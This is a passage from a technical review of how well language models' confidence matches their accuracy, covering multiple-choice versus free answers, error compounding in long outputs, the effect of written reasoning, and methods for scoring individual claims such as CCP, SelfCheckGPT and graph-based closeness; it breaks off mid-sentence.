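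A language model writes one token at a time, so to make answers that mean "Paris" less likely, it has to start changing probabilities at the first token, possibly before the word "Paris" appears. It can do this only if it can already predict how likely its own answer is to mean "Paris", though it doesn't need to know whether Paris is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with such predictions at every token could compute the adjusted probabilities with a small additional circuit, but this doesn't prove that training would produce the circuit.

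Multiple choice is the easiest case because the whole answer is one token, the letter, so the next-token distribution is already the model's prediction of its own answer. A base model can probably still make this prediction for a free answer of a few words.

Two common practices undermine the argument. Companies usually train chat models further with rewards or human preferences, and this training does not minimize the cross-entropy loss on text. Calibration could survive it, but the theory gives no reason to expect that. Chat models also often reason in writing before they answer. The argument requires a model to be able to predict its final answer before it starts writing, and a model that needs several steps to solve a problem usually can't.

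### Tests on four datasets

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions on GSM8K, TriviaQA, competition-level mathematics problems from OpenMathInstruct-2, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models of the time. They ran more than 650 experiments with base and instruction-tuned models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, with written reasoning. They sampled 50 responses per question and grouped them by final answer, using another language model where simple rules were not enough.

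Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, whereas in the multiple-choice results of Kadavath and colleagues, calibration improved with size. Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

In a comparison of three related 7-billion-parameter models, the base model (Mistral-7B) and a version trained to imitate example responses were both better calibrated than a third version, which had also gone through direct preference optimization (training that makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones). This fits the theory, since imitation training uses the same loss as pretraining. This loss of calibration may be reversible. In a quick experiment with a model trained on human feedback, Kadavath and colleagues largely restored calibration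 on three multiple-choice tests by dividing the scores behind the model's token probabilities by a single constant, 2.5.

Writing out their reasoning made the base models underconfident on mathematics. A model's confidence in an answer is the share of its attempts that reach that answer, so if 60% of attempts at a problem reach 42, its confidence in 42 is 0.6. On GSM8K the most common answer was almost always right, so the confidence was too low. This underconfidence comes partly from the definition, which compares the agreement between single attempts with the accuracy of the most common answer.

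Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed cause directly. They trained small add-ons for five base models to immediately output the final answer the model would otherwise have reached. Calibration error was low where the add-on learned to do this well, but high for written reasoning, where the add-on did badly, and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. The result supports the theory but doesn't settle it, because it rests on 15 data points from one family of models on one dataset.

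The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training data, so it allows for miscalibration on a benchmark like TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. Yet the 2022 models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when they could see the answer options, so listing the options may help in a way the theory doesn't cover.

### Agreement between free answers in newer models

The theory's guarantees don't cover the kind of training that nearly all models in use have had. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, measured the calibration of five such models with their Sem-ECE method. They sampled 50 answers to each question, had GPT-5.4 group the answers by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence.

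This share is biased upward because the method uses the same samples to pick the most common answer and to measure its share. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the true share of each is 0.5, but in ten samples the more common answer appears 6.2 times on average. The second version of the method therefore picks the answer using half the samples and measures its share in the other half. This removes the upward bias but adds a downward one, because the most common answer in the first half is sometimes not the model's most likely answer.

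The table compares the ECE of this second version with that of stated confidence on SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions.

| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | Stated ECE | Agreement ECE | HLE accuracy | Stated ECE | Agreement ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0.52 | 0.18 | 10% | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0.20 | 0.35 | 21% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
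| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.38 | 0.17 | 15% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.20 (no reasoning) | 23% | 0.61 | 0.35 | 7% | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 0.60 | 0.51 | 5% | 0.81 | 0.67 |

These five models are not well calibrated on SimpleQA, unlike the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested with a very similar measure. Agreement had a lower ECE than stated confidence in 12 of 15 comparisons, including those on a third set of questions, about little-known subjects. This result may somewhat overstate the advantage of agreement, because Wang and colleagues entered a confidence of 100% whenever they could not read a stated confidence from a response.

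Splitting the samples lowered the ECE in all 15 comparisons, but never by more than 0.02, so it matters much less than the choice between agreement and stated confidence. A lower ECE is also not always more accurate, because any downward bias in an overconfident model's confidence makes its ECE look better. Wang and colleagues show that on some hard questions the split version is further from the true value.

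The main weakness of agreement as a measure of confidence is that a model can repeat the same mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 often did this on SimpleQA. In the unsplit version, its most common answer made up 83.5% of its answers on average, but was correct only 48% of the time. Its stated confidence was closer to its accuracy.

When a question has several correct answers, agreement between a model's sampled answers underestimates how likely they are to be correct. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) reports that as the number of correct answers grew, Llama 3.1 70B became more accurate while most confidence estimates fell. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each question and measured how varied they were, expecting more variety where the model didn't know the answer. On HumanEval, this signal got worse as the models grew, because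 the larger ones wrote many different correct programs. Multiple-choice questions with one correct letter don't have this problem.

### The same questions in both formats

Most comparisons of multiple-choice and free answers use different questions for each format. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) used the same questions for both. Six models answered the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA twice, once freely and once by choosing from the correct answer and three plausible wrong ones in random order, and stated their confidence each time.

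| Model | Accuracy, free | Accuracy, options | ECE, free | ECE, options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20.4% | 65.4% | 0.612 | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 47.4% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 44.6% | 0.799 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 44.0% | 0.810 | 0.361 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5% | 45.6% | 0.799 | 0.367 |

Adding answer choices lowers the ECE by 0.41 to 0.45 for every model, and Chhikara concludes that they improve the alignment of confidence with accuracy. But a program that ignored the question and always reported 80% confidence would come within 0.06 of all twelve ECEs in the table. Its ECE would be 0.449 on GPT-4o's free answers and 0.066 on its multiple-choice answers. The models' average confidence therefore probably stayed near 80% in both formats, while their accuracy rose to about that level. An AUROC for each format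 would show whether the models also got better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, which the ECE doesn't measure.

Some of the increase in accuracy comes from lucky guesses. If a model knows the answers it gets right without seeing options, and picks at random among four options for the rest, its accuracy rises from a to a + (1 − a)/4. GPT-4o would rise from 35% to 51%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 6% to 29%. Guessing could account for 16 of GPT-4o's 38 extra percentage points and 24 of Llama's 39. Lucky guesses also limit how large the measured calibration error can be. A model that knows nothing and always reports 100% confidence has an ECE of 1 on free answers, but only 0.75 when there are four options.

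The rest of the increase comes from what the options reveal. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes how a model can calculate a wrong value, find that it isn't on the list, and pick the nearest option, which is often correct. A model can't correct a free answer this way. Options can also mislead a model. In Chhikara's experiment, GPT-4o got 1,569 questions right only when it saw the options, and 137 right only when it didn't.

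More recent models still score higher on most factual questions when given answer options, though the difference is smaller. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on 150 news questions in both formats. The accuracy gap was about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, 13% for Grok 4, 15% for GPT-5 and 22% for the older GPT-4o-mini. On MMLU, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found a gap of 9.2 percentage points across five models.

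Two results go against the pattern. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the models scored 99.2% without options and 94.3% with them on BBQ, a test of social bias. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven models six clinical cases in both formats, and 16 of the 42 verdicts changed with the format. Ten answers passed only as free responses and six only as multiple choice. Six cases are weak evidence about which format is easier in medicine, but the results suggest that the two can test different things. All of these newer comparisons measure only accuracy, so they show how much easier the options make a question but not how they affect confidence.

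### Marking errors and difficulty

Free answers need a judge that may reject correct ones and so make a model look overconfident, whereas a program can grade multiple-choice answers without error. Chhikara first used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had each model judge its own answers. Llama 3 8B accepted nearly twice as many of its own answers as GPT-4o-mini had, yet its expected calibration error (ECE) on free answers only fell from 0.810 to 0.790. The largest change in ECE for any model was 0.028.

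Marking errors are therefore unlikely to explain a gap of more than 0.4. To explain GPT-4o's gap, the judge would have had to wrongly reject 41 of every 100 answers, or nearly two thirds of those it did not accept as correct. This estimate applies to names, dates and places, which are easy to mark. Marking errors could explain more of the gap for essays, where judges disagree more often.

Difficulty has a much larger effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Their stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic questions from the LSAT, a law school entrance exam, which they answered correctly 58.6% of the time. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident. All three sets were multiple-choice,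 so that format does not guarantee good calibration.

Different question sets also differ in subject, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty changes. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability for any guess, so answers can't be marked incorrectly. Between the 1-year and 20-year ranges, the real probability rose from 9.6% to 92.0%, while average confidence rose only from 34.2% to 80.5%.

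Both models and people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute it to regression toward the mean, because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so varies less than accuracy does. Removing the options from a question usually makes it harder, so this effect would produce overconfidence on free answers even if the format had no other influence.

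Results for Claude Opus 4.6 fit this account. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.069 for the model, with 76% accuracy. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.20 on SimpleQA, with 48% accuracy, and 0.46 on HLE, with 21% accuracy. The comparison is rough because the studies used different prompts. Difficulty can't be the only cause, because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an ECE of 0.344 on ConfidenceBench with 55% accuracy, much higher than Claude's on SimpleQA, where accuracy was similar.

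Difficult questions don't always make models overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues found no relation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG Bench tasks, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that models were calibrated on hard trivia as well as on easier questions. Both studies used base models and measured confidence by the probabilities of their answers, whereas Michael and colleagues asked chat and reasoning models to state their confidence as a number. Models are overconfident on hard questions when their confidence doesn't fall along with their accuracy, which depends on how they were trained and how their confidence is measured.

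## How does self-assessment change as the output grows longer?

A model that is rarely wrong about any single claim will still usually make an error somewhere in a long text. Suppose a page makes 50 claims, each with a 95% chance of being correct, and the claims are independent. The chance that all of them are correct is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077

A model that gives such pages a confidence of 0.077 is calibrated, but the number doesn't help the reader much, because the reader needs to know which claims to check. The average page has two or three wrong claims, and throwing it away wastes more than 45 correct ones.

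Small calibration errors also compound. If a model is 97% confident in each of 50 claims on a page, but each has a 95% chance of being correct, multiplying its confidences gives a 22% chance that the whole page is correct, nearly three times the true chance of 8%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps at which its chance of a flawless run falls to s is

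H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% chance of completing every step correctly (s = 0.5), the formula gives a length of about 14 steps at 95% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. It assumes that accuracy is constant, steps fail independently and the model never corrects a mistake.

How confident a model should be that a whole page is correct depends on how its errors cluster as well as on how common they are. Suppose each page makes 50 claims, and each claim independently has a 95% chance of being correct. About 7.7% of pages would then be entirely correct. If instead half the pages have no errors, and each claim on the other half has a 90% chance of being correct, the average accuracy is still 95%, but just over half the pages are entirely correct.

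### Do errors lead to more errors?

A language model conditions each new token on the text it has already written, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for everything after it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied this with yes-or-no questions, such as whether 9677 is prime. ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and explained afterwards. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and supported this with a false calculation, 13 × 745 = 9677.

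Zhang and colleagues then asked about the supporting claims in a new session, for example whether 13 is a factor of 9677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. So the models had written many false claims that they could recognize as false, apparently to stay consistent with the first word of the answer. For the prime numbers, however, the right reply to every check was "no", so a model that tends to say "no" would also do well. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed most wrong answers, but about 95% of the remaining ones still contained a false claim of this kind.

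The models were likely to get these questions wrong because they committed to an answer before working it out. The effect seems weaker in ordinary text. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of different lengths. The share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. To see whether early errors were the cause, they changed a fact in the first sentence, such as a birth date, and let the model continue. Accuracy in the second sentence fell by only half a percentage point, and the text after the first sentence was no less accurate overall.

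The number of facts available made more difference. When GPT-4o wrote 400 words about one part of a person's life, it was two to three points less accurate than when it split them between two parts. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of facts it can recall reliably. Their experiment doesn't rule out snowballing, though, because few sentences in a biography depend on the exact birth date.

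False claims cluster, at least in small models. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this in responses that mixed supported and unsupported claims. In an eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, roughly 50% of claims that followed an unsupported claim were also unsupported, compared with 29% of those that followed a supported one, a ratio of 1.71. The ratio was only 1.08 in the smallest version, which made errors most of the time anyway. Clusters can also form without one error causing the next, for example when a biography reaches a period the model knows little about.

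Chakrabarti also found that the later errors in a run are harder to detect. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's samples differ in meaning, with higher values indicating more uncertainty. In the same model, it averaged 0.255 for the first false claim in a run and 0.167 for the false claims that directly followed, which were more than twice as numerous. A false claim probably makes the samples that continue from it agree more with each other, so later errors look more certain than the first.

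Past errors have a clearer effect when each step builds on the last. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They put errors into a chosen share of the earlier totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. A step counted as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The largest models were nearly perfect when the history had no errors, but without written reasoning they got worse as the share of errors rose. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did as well when every earlier total was wrong as when none were, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers.

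### Accuracy along a single answer

The best evidence on confidence within one long output comes from SALT, a benchmark by Amit and colleagues. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six tasks with a single exact answer. An atom is the smallest unit with its own meaning, such as a matrix entry, and a line is a larger group, such as a row.

| Task | What the model writes | Average atoms per answer |
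|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | The product of two matrices | 3 |
| Kronecker product | Every entry of one matrix times every entry of another | 29 |
| Code | The output of a given Python function | 13 |
| First-order logic | The truth value of each variable that follows from given formulas | 21 |
| DNA translation | The complement of each letter in a sequence | 97 |
| Words collection | Every word of one kind in a passage, in order | 20 |

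Accuracy was higher near the start of an answer than near the end. When 15% of the earlier atoms were wrong, the next one was correct only about half the time. The pattern held on most tasks, although earlier errors mattered less for code and more for the Kronecker product.

The marking method accounts for some of this. A program compares each atom with the one in the same position in the correct answer. If the correct answer is "red blue red green" and the model leaves out "blue", the two words after the gap are in the wrong positions and both count as errors. A single omission can look like a long run of mistakes. When Amit and colleagues used a method that allows for gaps, measured accuracy rose on all tasks, especially in logic. Hard prompts also produce both early and late errors, without the early ones causing the late ones.

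To isolate the effect of past errors, Amit and colleagues edited answers to the DNA task, where each correct letter depends only on the prompt. They changed some earlier letters from right to wrong or wrong to right, then had the model write the next letter again. Adding errors lowered the chance of a correct letter by 23 percentage points on average, and removing errors raised it by 12. Errors anywhere in the earlier text had about twice the effect of errors in the last ten letters.

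Past errors therefore do cause later ones, but they explain only part of the original pattern. On average, each 10-point drop in the share of correct earlier letters lowered the chance of a correct next letter by about 4 points. At that rate, getting 15% of the letters wrong would lower that chance by about 6 points, far too little to bring a nearly perfect model down to 50%. The relationship isn't linear, and the edits cover only one task, but hard prompts and shifted positions probably account for much of the rest of the pattern.

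Accuracy seems to fall with length even when there are no past errors. In the statistical model that Amit and colleagues fitted, the chance of a correct letter after an entirely correct prefix falls from 92% at the start of the answer to about 23% at the longest lengths. This is a large drop, since random guessing among four letters would give 25%. Amit and colleagues call the effect of length bounded, because on average 95% of the decline happens within the first 67 letters, and they consider past errors the main cause of later ones. The link between length and accuracy is only a correlation, since the experiment did not vary length independently.

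Token probability doesn't fall enough to match this loss of accuracy. The ECE of the average token probability rose from about 0.2 near the start of the answers to more than 0.5 near the end. Replacing each score with the accuracy of similar scores in a training set kept the ECE much lower through most of the answer but made the scores worse at ranking atoms.

### Finding the wrong part

AUROC can be much different when measured across several answers than within a single answer. Suppose a model answers two prompts with ten atoms each. On the easy prompt, it gets nine right and gives all ten a confidence of 0.9. On the hard prompt, it gets one right and gives all ten a confidence of 0.3. The AUROC over the pooled atoms is 0.90, but within each answer it is 0.5, because every atom has the same score.

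SALT's results resemble this example. For many models, the AUROC for atoms within the same answer was between 0.45 and 0.7, and the confidence scores of correct and incorrect atoms overlapped heavily. When Amit and colleagues pooled all answers, lines were easier to rank than atoms, though some of that advantage could again come from differences between prompts. This gap was small for DNA and large for words collection.

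*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports a similar gap for complete responses, using four scores based on token probabilities. In all 60 combinations of model, dataset and score, the scores separated correct from incorrect responses better across questions than among responses to the same question, although the difference was statistically clear in only 34. A user who wants to know which of several attempts to trust, or which line of an answer to check, faces the harder version of the problem.

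On SALT, scores based on token probabilities beat P(True) and stated confidence in both calibration and ranking. The sum of an atom's log probabilities ranked atoms best. Stated confidence may have done worse partly because it often hardly varies. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that small models gave the highest possible confidence in 87% to 97% of their responses, with AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683. The models tested on SALT also had to rate all the atoms of an answer in one prompt, which may be harder than rating a single claim.

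These results may not apply to essays or reports. The answers average about 31 atoms, which is short for a benchmark of long outputs, and most of the tasks are mechanical. The order of the token-based scores agreed fairly well with their order on AIME, a mathematics competition, but only weakly with their order on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Amit and colleagues didn't test sampling agreement or probes, so poor ranking within an answer may be a weakness of the scores they used. Methods that score each factual claim in a text separately may do better.

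### Does written reasoning help or harm?

Amit and colleagues compared models trained to reason with models that were not, and also prompted ordinary models to reason step by step. Reasoning made the answers more accurate and lowered the ECE, but it also lowered the AUROC. The size of the AUROC drop is unclear because the main text reports 23.3%, while an appendix reports median drops of about 5% for reasoning models and 2% for prompting. These drops would reduce an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.61, 0.76 and 0.78, respectively.

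A lower AUROC doesn't necessarily make a model less useful. Suppose a model without reasoning writes 100 atoms. It assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 60 correct atoms and 10 wrong ones, and 0.5 to the other 30, which are all wrong. The AUROC is 0.875. With reasoning, the model corrects those 30 atoms and raises their confidence to 0.9. The AUROC drops to 0.5 because the 10 remaining errors have the same confidence as the correct atoms. But a user who accepts every atom at 0.9 now gets 100 atoms with 10 errors, instead of 70 atoms with the same 10 errors.

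Other researchers find that reasoning improves models' confidence estimates. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on six sets of questions. The reasoning models did better on every calibration and ranking measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the benefit. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than GLM-4 (57% against 64%) but had a higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64) and a lower ECE.

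Yoon and colleagues measured stated confidence in short answers, whereas the ranking loss on SALT appears in scores computed mainly from the token probabilities of a longer final answer. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested several sources of confidence on the same questions, using models that answer questions about images. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio for three ways of running Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ranking of answers and 0 for a random one.

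| Source of confidence | Direct answer | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Self-report, similar to P(True) | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Agreement between ten samples | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Accuracy rose from 64% to 70% with prompting and to 80% with training. Reasoning made token probability nearly useless for ranking answers but made sampling agreement much better. On a task of identifying pet breeds, however, prompting the model to reason halved the score for sampling agreement.

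Welch and colleagues attribute the worse self-assessment to the written reasoning, which makes the final answer easy to predict even when it is wrong. They tested this on 3,900 general-knowledge questions about images by hiding every mention of the answer in the reasoning and recalculating the answer's token probability. The rejection ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 measured without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. The answers themselves didn't change, so the improvement can't be due to the model making different errors.

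Much of the apparent conflict between Yoon and colleagues and Amit and colleagues therefore comes from measuring different things. Written reasoning can make the probability of the final tokens less informative while improving the model's stated confidence or the agreement between its samples. (In base models, reasoning also breaks calibration because they can't predict their answer before they start writing.)

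The evidence on stated confidence is mixed. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) argues that allowing more reasoning makes models overconfident, using stated probabilities as the measure. This could be true even if reasoning models are better calibrated than ordinary ones, because it compares different amounts of reasoning within one model. Researchers also disagree about why calibration improves. Amit and colleagues find that higher accuracy explains the whole gain on SALT, and *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) also reports that the more accurate reasoning models are better calibrated. But accuracy can't explain the GLM-Z1 result. Yoon and colleagues instead credit considering alternatives and backtracking, because calibration got worse when they removed these steps from the reasoning.

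A model's reasoning may contain useful signs of doubt, which SALT leaves out because it scores only the final answer. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses the token confidences along the reasoning to predict whether the answer is correct, without using the question or the text.

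## How can each claim in a long text be given its own confidence?

Researchers have five main ways to score each claim in a text. They can use the probabilities of the words that express the claim, the share of resampled texts that support it, the model's answers to questions about it, a number the model writes for it, or a probe on the model's activations.

To compare them, suppose a model writes, "Vincent van Gogh, who sold only one painting in his lifetime, was born in 1853 and taught at a school in Ramsgate." It then answers the same prompt five more times.

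| Claim | True? | Texts that support it | Texts that contradict it | Texts that don't mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh sold only one painting in his lifetime | No, a popular misconception | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Van Gogh was born in 1853 | Yes | 4 | 1 (it gives 1854) | 0 |
| Van Gogh taught at a school in Ramsgate | Yes, but few biographies mention it | 1 | 0 | 4 |

### Token probabilities

The simplest score for a claim is the product of the probabilities of its words. Suppose that after "Van Gogh was born in", the model gives "1853" a probability of 0.45, "Zundert" (his birthplace) 0.40 and "1854" 0.05. The product for the birth-year claim can't exceed 0.45, even though the model gives "1853" nine times the probability of "1854". The score is low mainly because the sentence could also have continued with a place.

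Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, designed claim-conditioned probability (CCP) to remove this kind of hesitation. A model can be unsure what to talk about next, how to word it, or which fact is right, and only doubt about the fact is a sign of a possible error. For each word, CCP is

CCP = (probability of alternatives with the same meaning) / (probability of alternatives with the same or a contradictory meaning)

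The method takes the ten most probable alternatives at each position and substitutes each one into the claim. A small natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, then compares each new version with the original. "Zundert" neither confirms nor contradicts "1853", so it is left out of the calculation, and the CCP of "1853" is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.90. The probabilities of synonyms are added to that of the original word. If "painting" has a probability of 0.50, "canvas" 0.30 and "drawing" 0.02, the CCP of "painting" is 0.80 / 0.82, or 0.98. The claim's confidence is the product of the CCPs of its words, with function words such as "the" counted as 1.

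To apply this to a text, Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4 split it into claims and then matched each claim's words to the original tokens. They could not match about 5% of the claims from one model, Vicuna 13B. They tested the method on biographies of 100 famous people, with labels from FActScore's automatic marker.

| AUROC | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 13B | Jais 13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
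| Product of word probabilities | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

OpenAI's interface returned only five alternatives per position for GPT-3.5, but this explains little of CCP's low score, since going from ten alternatives to five lowered the score by only 0.02 in a separate test. On 100 Vicuna claims labeled by people, CCP had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.72 for FActScore's grader, which had access to Wikipedia. With so few claims, the difference could easily be due to chance.

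CCP doesn't lower a claim's score because the detail is rarely mentioned. If the model gives "Ramsgate" 0.60, "England" 0.25 and "London" 0.05, the CCP is 0.60 / 0.65, or 0.92, however unusual it is to mention the school at all. But CCP doesn't catch the misconception that Van Gogh sold only one painting. A model trained on many texts that repeat it will give "one" a much higher probability than any contradictory alternative.

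Measurements of how much time CCP adds differ. Fadeeva and colleagues measured an 8% increase in running time, or 3% with a smaller NLI model, not counting the time to split the text and match the claims. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026) reported in *Kernel Token Contradiction* that the versions of CCP that matched their own method's accuracy added 46% to generation time on a GPU and up to 369% on a CPU.

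Their method (KTC) replaces the NLI model with word statistics from Wikipedia. "699" and "499" tend to appear next to the same words, so one could replace the other in a text, and the method treats them as contradicting each other. "An" and "the" have different neighbors, so it treats them as compatible. Except where one token is the beginning of the other, the compatibility of two tokens is

w = 1 − (number of common neighbors they share) / (number of common neighbors each has)

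where the recommended setting looks at only the three to five most common neighbors. KTC then computes an entropy, a measure of spread, that is high only when the model divides its probability among several tokens and those tokens contradict each other. It adds 5.6% to generation time and needs no GPU.

Dentan and colleagues compared the methods on 9,359 claims from human-labeled texts that 16 open models wrote in English, French, German and Spanish. CCP had a slightly higher AUROC overall, but KTC was more precise on the claims each method rated most likely to be wrong. Up to the point where each method had caught a fifth of the errors, precision averaged 78% for KTC and 69% for CCP. Most of KTC's signal comes from ordinary token probabilities. Removing the Wikipedia statistics lowered the area under its precision-recall curve, which summarizes how well it finds errors, only from 0.476 to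 0.452.

### Agreement with resampled texts

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, started from the idea that a model will repeat what it knows and vary what it invents. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, then sampled 20 more passages for each prompt. For every sentence in the original passage, they asked a language model whether each of the 20 samples supported it. The score is the average of the answers:

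inconsistency = (1/N) Σ xₙ

where xₙ is 0 if sample n supports the sentence, 1 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if the reply is neither yes nor no.

People had marked 73% of the sentences as at least partly wrong. For finding these errors, SelfCheckGPT had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.93, compared with at most 0.88 for token probabilities and 0.73 for random scores. The method takes a lot of computation, because an average passage of eight sentences needs 20 extra passages and 160 checks. Four samples work nearly as well as 20, with correlations between passage scores and human judgments of 0.76 and 0.78. The correlation rose to 0.86 when Manakul and colleagues compared the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the samples, so agreement between samples is a useful but imperfect substitute for evidence.

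A single score for a whole sentence hides differences between its claims. Only one of the five resampled texts mentions Ramsgate, so at most one supports the entire Van Gogh sentence, and the sentence's confidence can't exceed 0.2. Scoring each claim by the share of texts that support it gives 1.0 for the painting, 0.8 for the birth year and 0.2 for Ramsgate, even though the painting claim is false and the Ramsgate claim is true.

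An obvious repair is to ignore texts that don't mention the claim:

confidence = supporting texts / (supporting texts + contradicting texts)

This raises the Ramsgate claim from 0.2 to 1.0. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tested both formulas and found that the repair makes the scores worse. On biographies by Llama 3 8B, it lowered the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.64 and raised the ECE from 0.10 to 0.37. The same happened with two other small models. The likely reason is that an invented detail is usually missing from the other texts, so nothing contradicts it. On average, a claim's absence from the other texts is evidence against it, even though it is misleading in the Ramsgate case.

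Vague claims also get higher agreement between samples. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* reports that agreement was lowest in the middle of a response. It suggests that this is because nearly every sample opens and ends with the same general statements, such as that someone made a significant impact in their field, while the middle contains specific facts that differ between samples.

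Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LUQ*, use an NLI model to measure how well one text supports a sentence from another:

support = exp(e) / (exp(e) + exp(c))

Here e and c are the NLI model's raw scores for "follows" and "contradicts". LUQ averages the support over all sentences and all pairs of texts, which gives one uncertainty score for the prompt. A variant uses atomic claims instead of sentences. The formula discards the score for "neither", which should be the highest when a text doesn't mention Ramsgate. The result then depends on whether the NLI model rates "follows" or "contradicts" higher, even though both are unlikely.

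One version of SelfCheckGPT uses the same fraction for contradictions, which is one minus this number, so the two methods differ mainly in that LUQ scores every sampled text and SelfCheckGPT scores only the original. In biographies by Gemini 1.0 Pro, their scores had nearly the same correlation with the share of supported claims (−0.85 for both). The correlations were weaker for GPT-4, at −0.60 for LUQ and −0.53 for SelfCheckGPT. GPT-4 declined 13% of the prompts, and its remaining scores were mostly close together, which left less variation to explain. These correlations measure how well a method picks out unreliable biographies, which is easier than picking out unreliable claims. Both uncertainty and errors were higher for people rarely mentioned on Wikipedia.

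### Using the links between claims

Agreement treats all supporting texts alike. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, also take into account what else those texts contain. They draw a graph with a node for every text and every claim, and connect a text to each claim it supports. The number of connections a claim has is its ordinary agreement score. Their preferred score is closeness, which in a connected graph of n nodes is

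closeness(v) = (n − 1) / Σ d(v, u)

where d(v, u) is the number of steps on the shortest path from claim v to node u. The Van Gogh example has eight nodes: three claims and five texts. The painting claim is one step from each text and two from each of the other claims, so its closeness is 7 / (5 + 4) = 0.78. If the text that mentions Ramsgate also gives the correct birth year, the birth-year claim has 7/11, or 0.64, and the Ramsgate claim has 7/17, or 0.41. If it is the text with the wrong year, the figures drop to 7/13, or 0.54, and 7/19, or 0.37. The Ramsgate claim's agreement is 0.2 in both cases. Closeness thus gives a rare claim some credit for appearing in a text whose other claims have wide support.

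The scores are not probabilities, so they need recalibration before use as confidence. Closeness also gives the misconception the highest score, because it is the claim with the most connections. The method needs five or ten full texts, a model to split them into claims and merge the matching ones, and a check of every claim against every text.

### Turning each claim into questions

To calculate semantic entropy, researchers group the sampled answers by meaning and take

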